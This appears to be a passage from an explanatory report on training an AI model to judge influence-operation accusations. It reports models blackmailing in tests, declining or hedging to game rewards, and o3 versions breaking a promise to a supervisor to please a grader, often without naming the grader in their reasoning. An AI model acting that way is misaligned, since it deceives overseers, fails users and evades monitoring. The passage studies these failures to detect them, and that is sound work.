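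A very different dataset, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), it matched the result that had taken 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model also did better in the wider audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

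Training on a large set of texts about the constitution, along with stories about AIs behaving well, also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents about different principles.

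For influence operations, the equivalent of the advice dataset would be conversations with people who are deciding whether to accuse someone. A moderator might want to ban a user on weak evidence, or a journalist on deadline might have a leaked list of supposed agents. The assistant's answers would explain why a false accusation is hard to undo and why agreeing with a government isn't the same as working for it.

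A developer probably needs to train the model on both cases, so that it learns to judge the evidence, and principles, so that it learns to decide what to say about a person. Principles alone won't teach it how common accounts run by influence operations are, or how much weight to give full-width punctuation. Blackmail is also a poor stand-in for this task, because a model can recognise blackmail as wrong without estimating any probabilities.

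Anthropic's result also suggests a way to check whether the assistant has learned to be careful about accusations in general. The developer can ask it whether a restaurant review is fake, whether a student used a chatbot, or whether a colleague leaked a document. If it has become careful about Russian bots but still accuses students based on one paragraph, it has only learned to handle the kind of question it was trained on.

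### How the training can go wrong

The easiest posts to obtain come from old campaigns, many of them Russian, so a model may learn what a Russian troll sounded like in 2016. Tian and colleagues found that their detector relied on different rhetorical features for each of three campaigns. Schneider and colleagues report that earlier content-based detectors scored from 0.74 to 0.99, depending on the campaign and platform. A model that has learned the style of particular campaigns will do well on new posts from them and badly on a campaign that the developer left out of training. Its estimate that a genuine voter's post belongs to an operation will also jump if someone rewrites the post in the clumsy English of the 2016 trolls. Training on more recent campaigns from other countries would help, but few of their posts are public.

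The model may also learn the artificial base rate of its training set. To check, the developer can add up the probabilities the model gives to 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to operations. The total should be about 100. If it is 3,000, the model is behaving as though 30% of the accounts belonged to operations. The developer can also ask about "an account on X" with no other details, so that the answer depends only on the model's starting assumption.

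Hedging everything is harder to notice because the training figures can look healthy. In the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, because declining carries no penalty. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar failure, which it calls an "abstention trap". When a wrong answer lost 1 point and declining lost none, a model could start declining so early in training that it never discovered which questions it could answer. A developer can spot this by checking whether the model answers a falling share of easy questions, such as whether a known clone of *The Independent* is a forgery. A model that always reports a probability can also hedge, by saying 1% about every account. Its estimate will then stay at 1% even after the developer adds a published attribution to the file.

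Political bias can come from the labels. If a training set contained the Internet Research Agency's accounts, which posed mostly as right-wing Americans, and equal numbers of genuine users on each side, a model could learn that being right-wing multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an operation by about 2.7. That may fairly describe one agency's work before 2018, but it is no reason to suspect a conservative voter today. The sign of this bias is that the gap between the model's estimates for matched left-wing and right-wing posts is larger after training than before.

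The developer can remove political opinion as a clue by using the same ratio of operation accounts to genuine ones on each political side. If current operations do favour one side, the model will lose a little accuracy. That loss seems acceptable, because political opinion is weak evidence about any one person and mistakes based on it would all affect the same group.

#### Pleasing the grader

A model may learn to predict what its graders like instead of what is true. It will report foreign influence operations if graders like answers that expose them, or hedge if graders prefer caution. The model could still pass ordinary tests, because an honest model and one that is trying to please an honest grader give the same answers.

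*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate the two. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

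A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main change was the fall to 9% when it believed that honesty would score well. These were unfinished models, so the result doesn't show how often a released assistant would break such a promise.

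A developer could use the same method here, training one copy of the assistant on documents saying that graders reward catching foreign agents and another on documents saying that graders reward clearing people. Both sets would also say that the developer wants accurate probabilities. If the first copy gives an ordinary account a 20% chance of being part of an influence operation and the second gives it 1%, the assistant is following the grader's preference. Stating that preference in the prompt is less reliable, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised this as a test and chose the answer they thought would look good.

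Reading the model's reasoning takes less effort, but it misses some cases. On tests designed to reveal whether a model acts to please its grader, two versions of o3 did so in 39–42% of their transcripts but mentioned the grader in only 30–32%.
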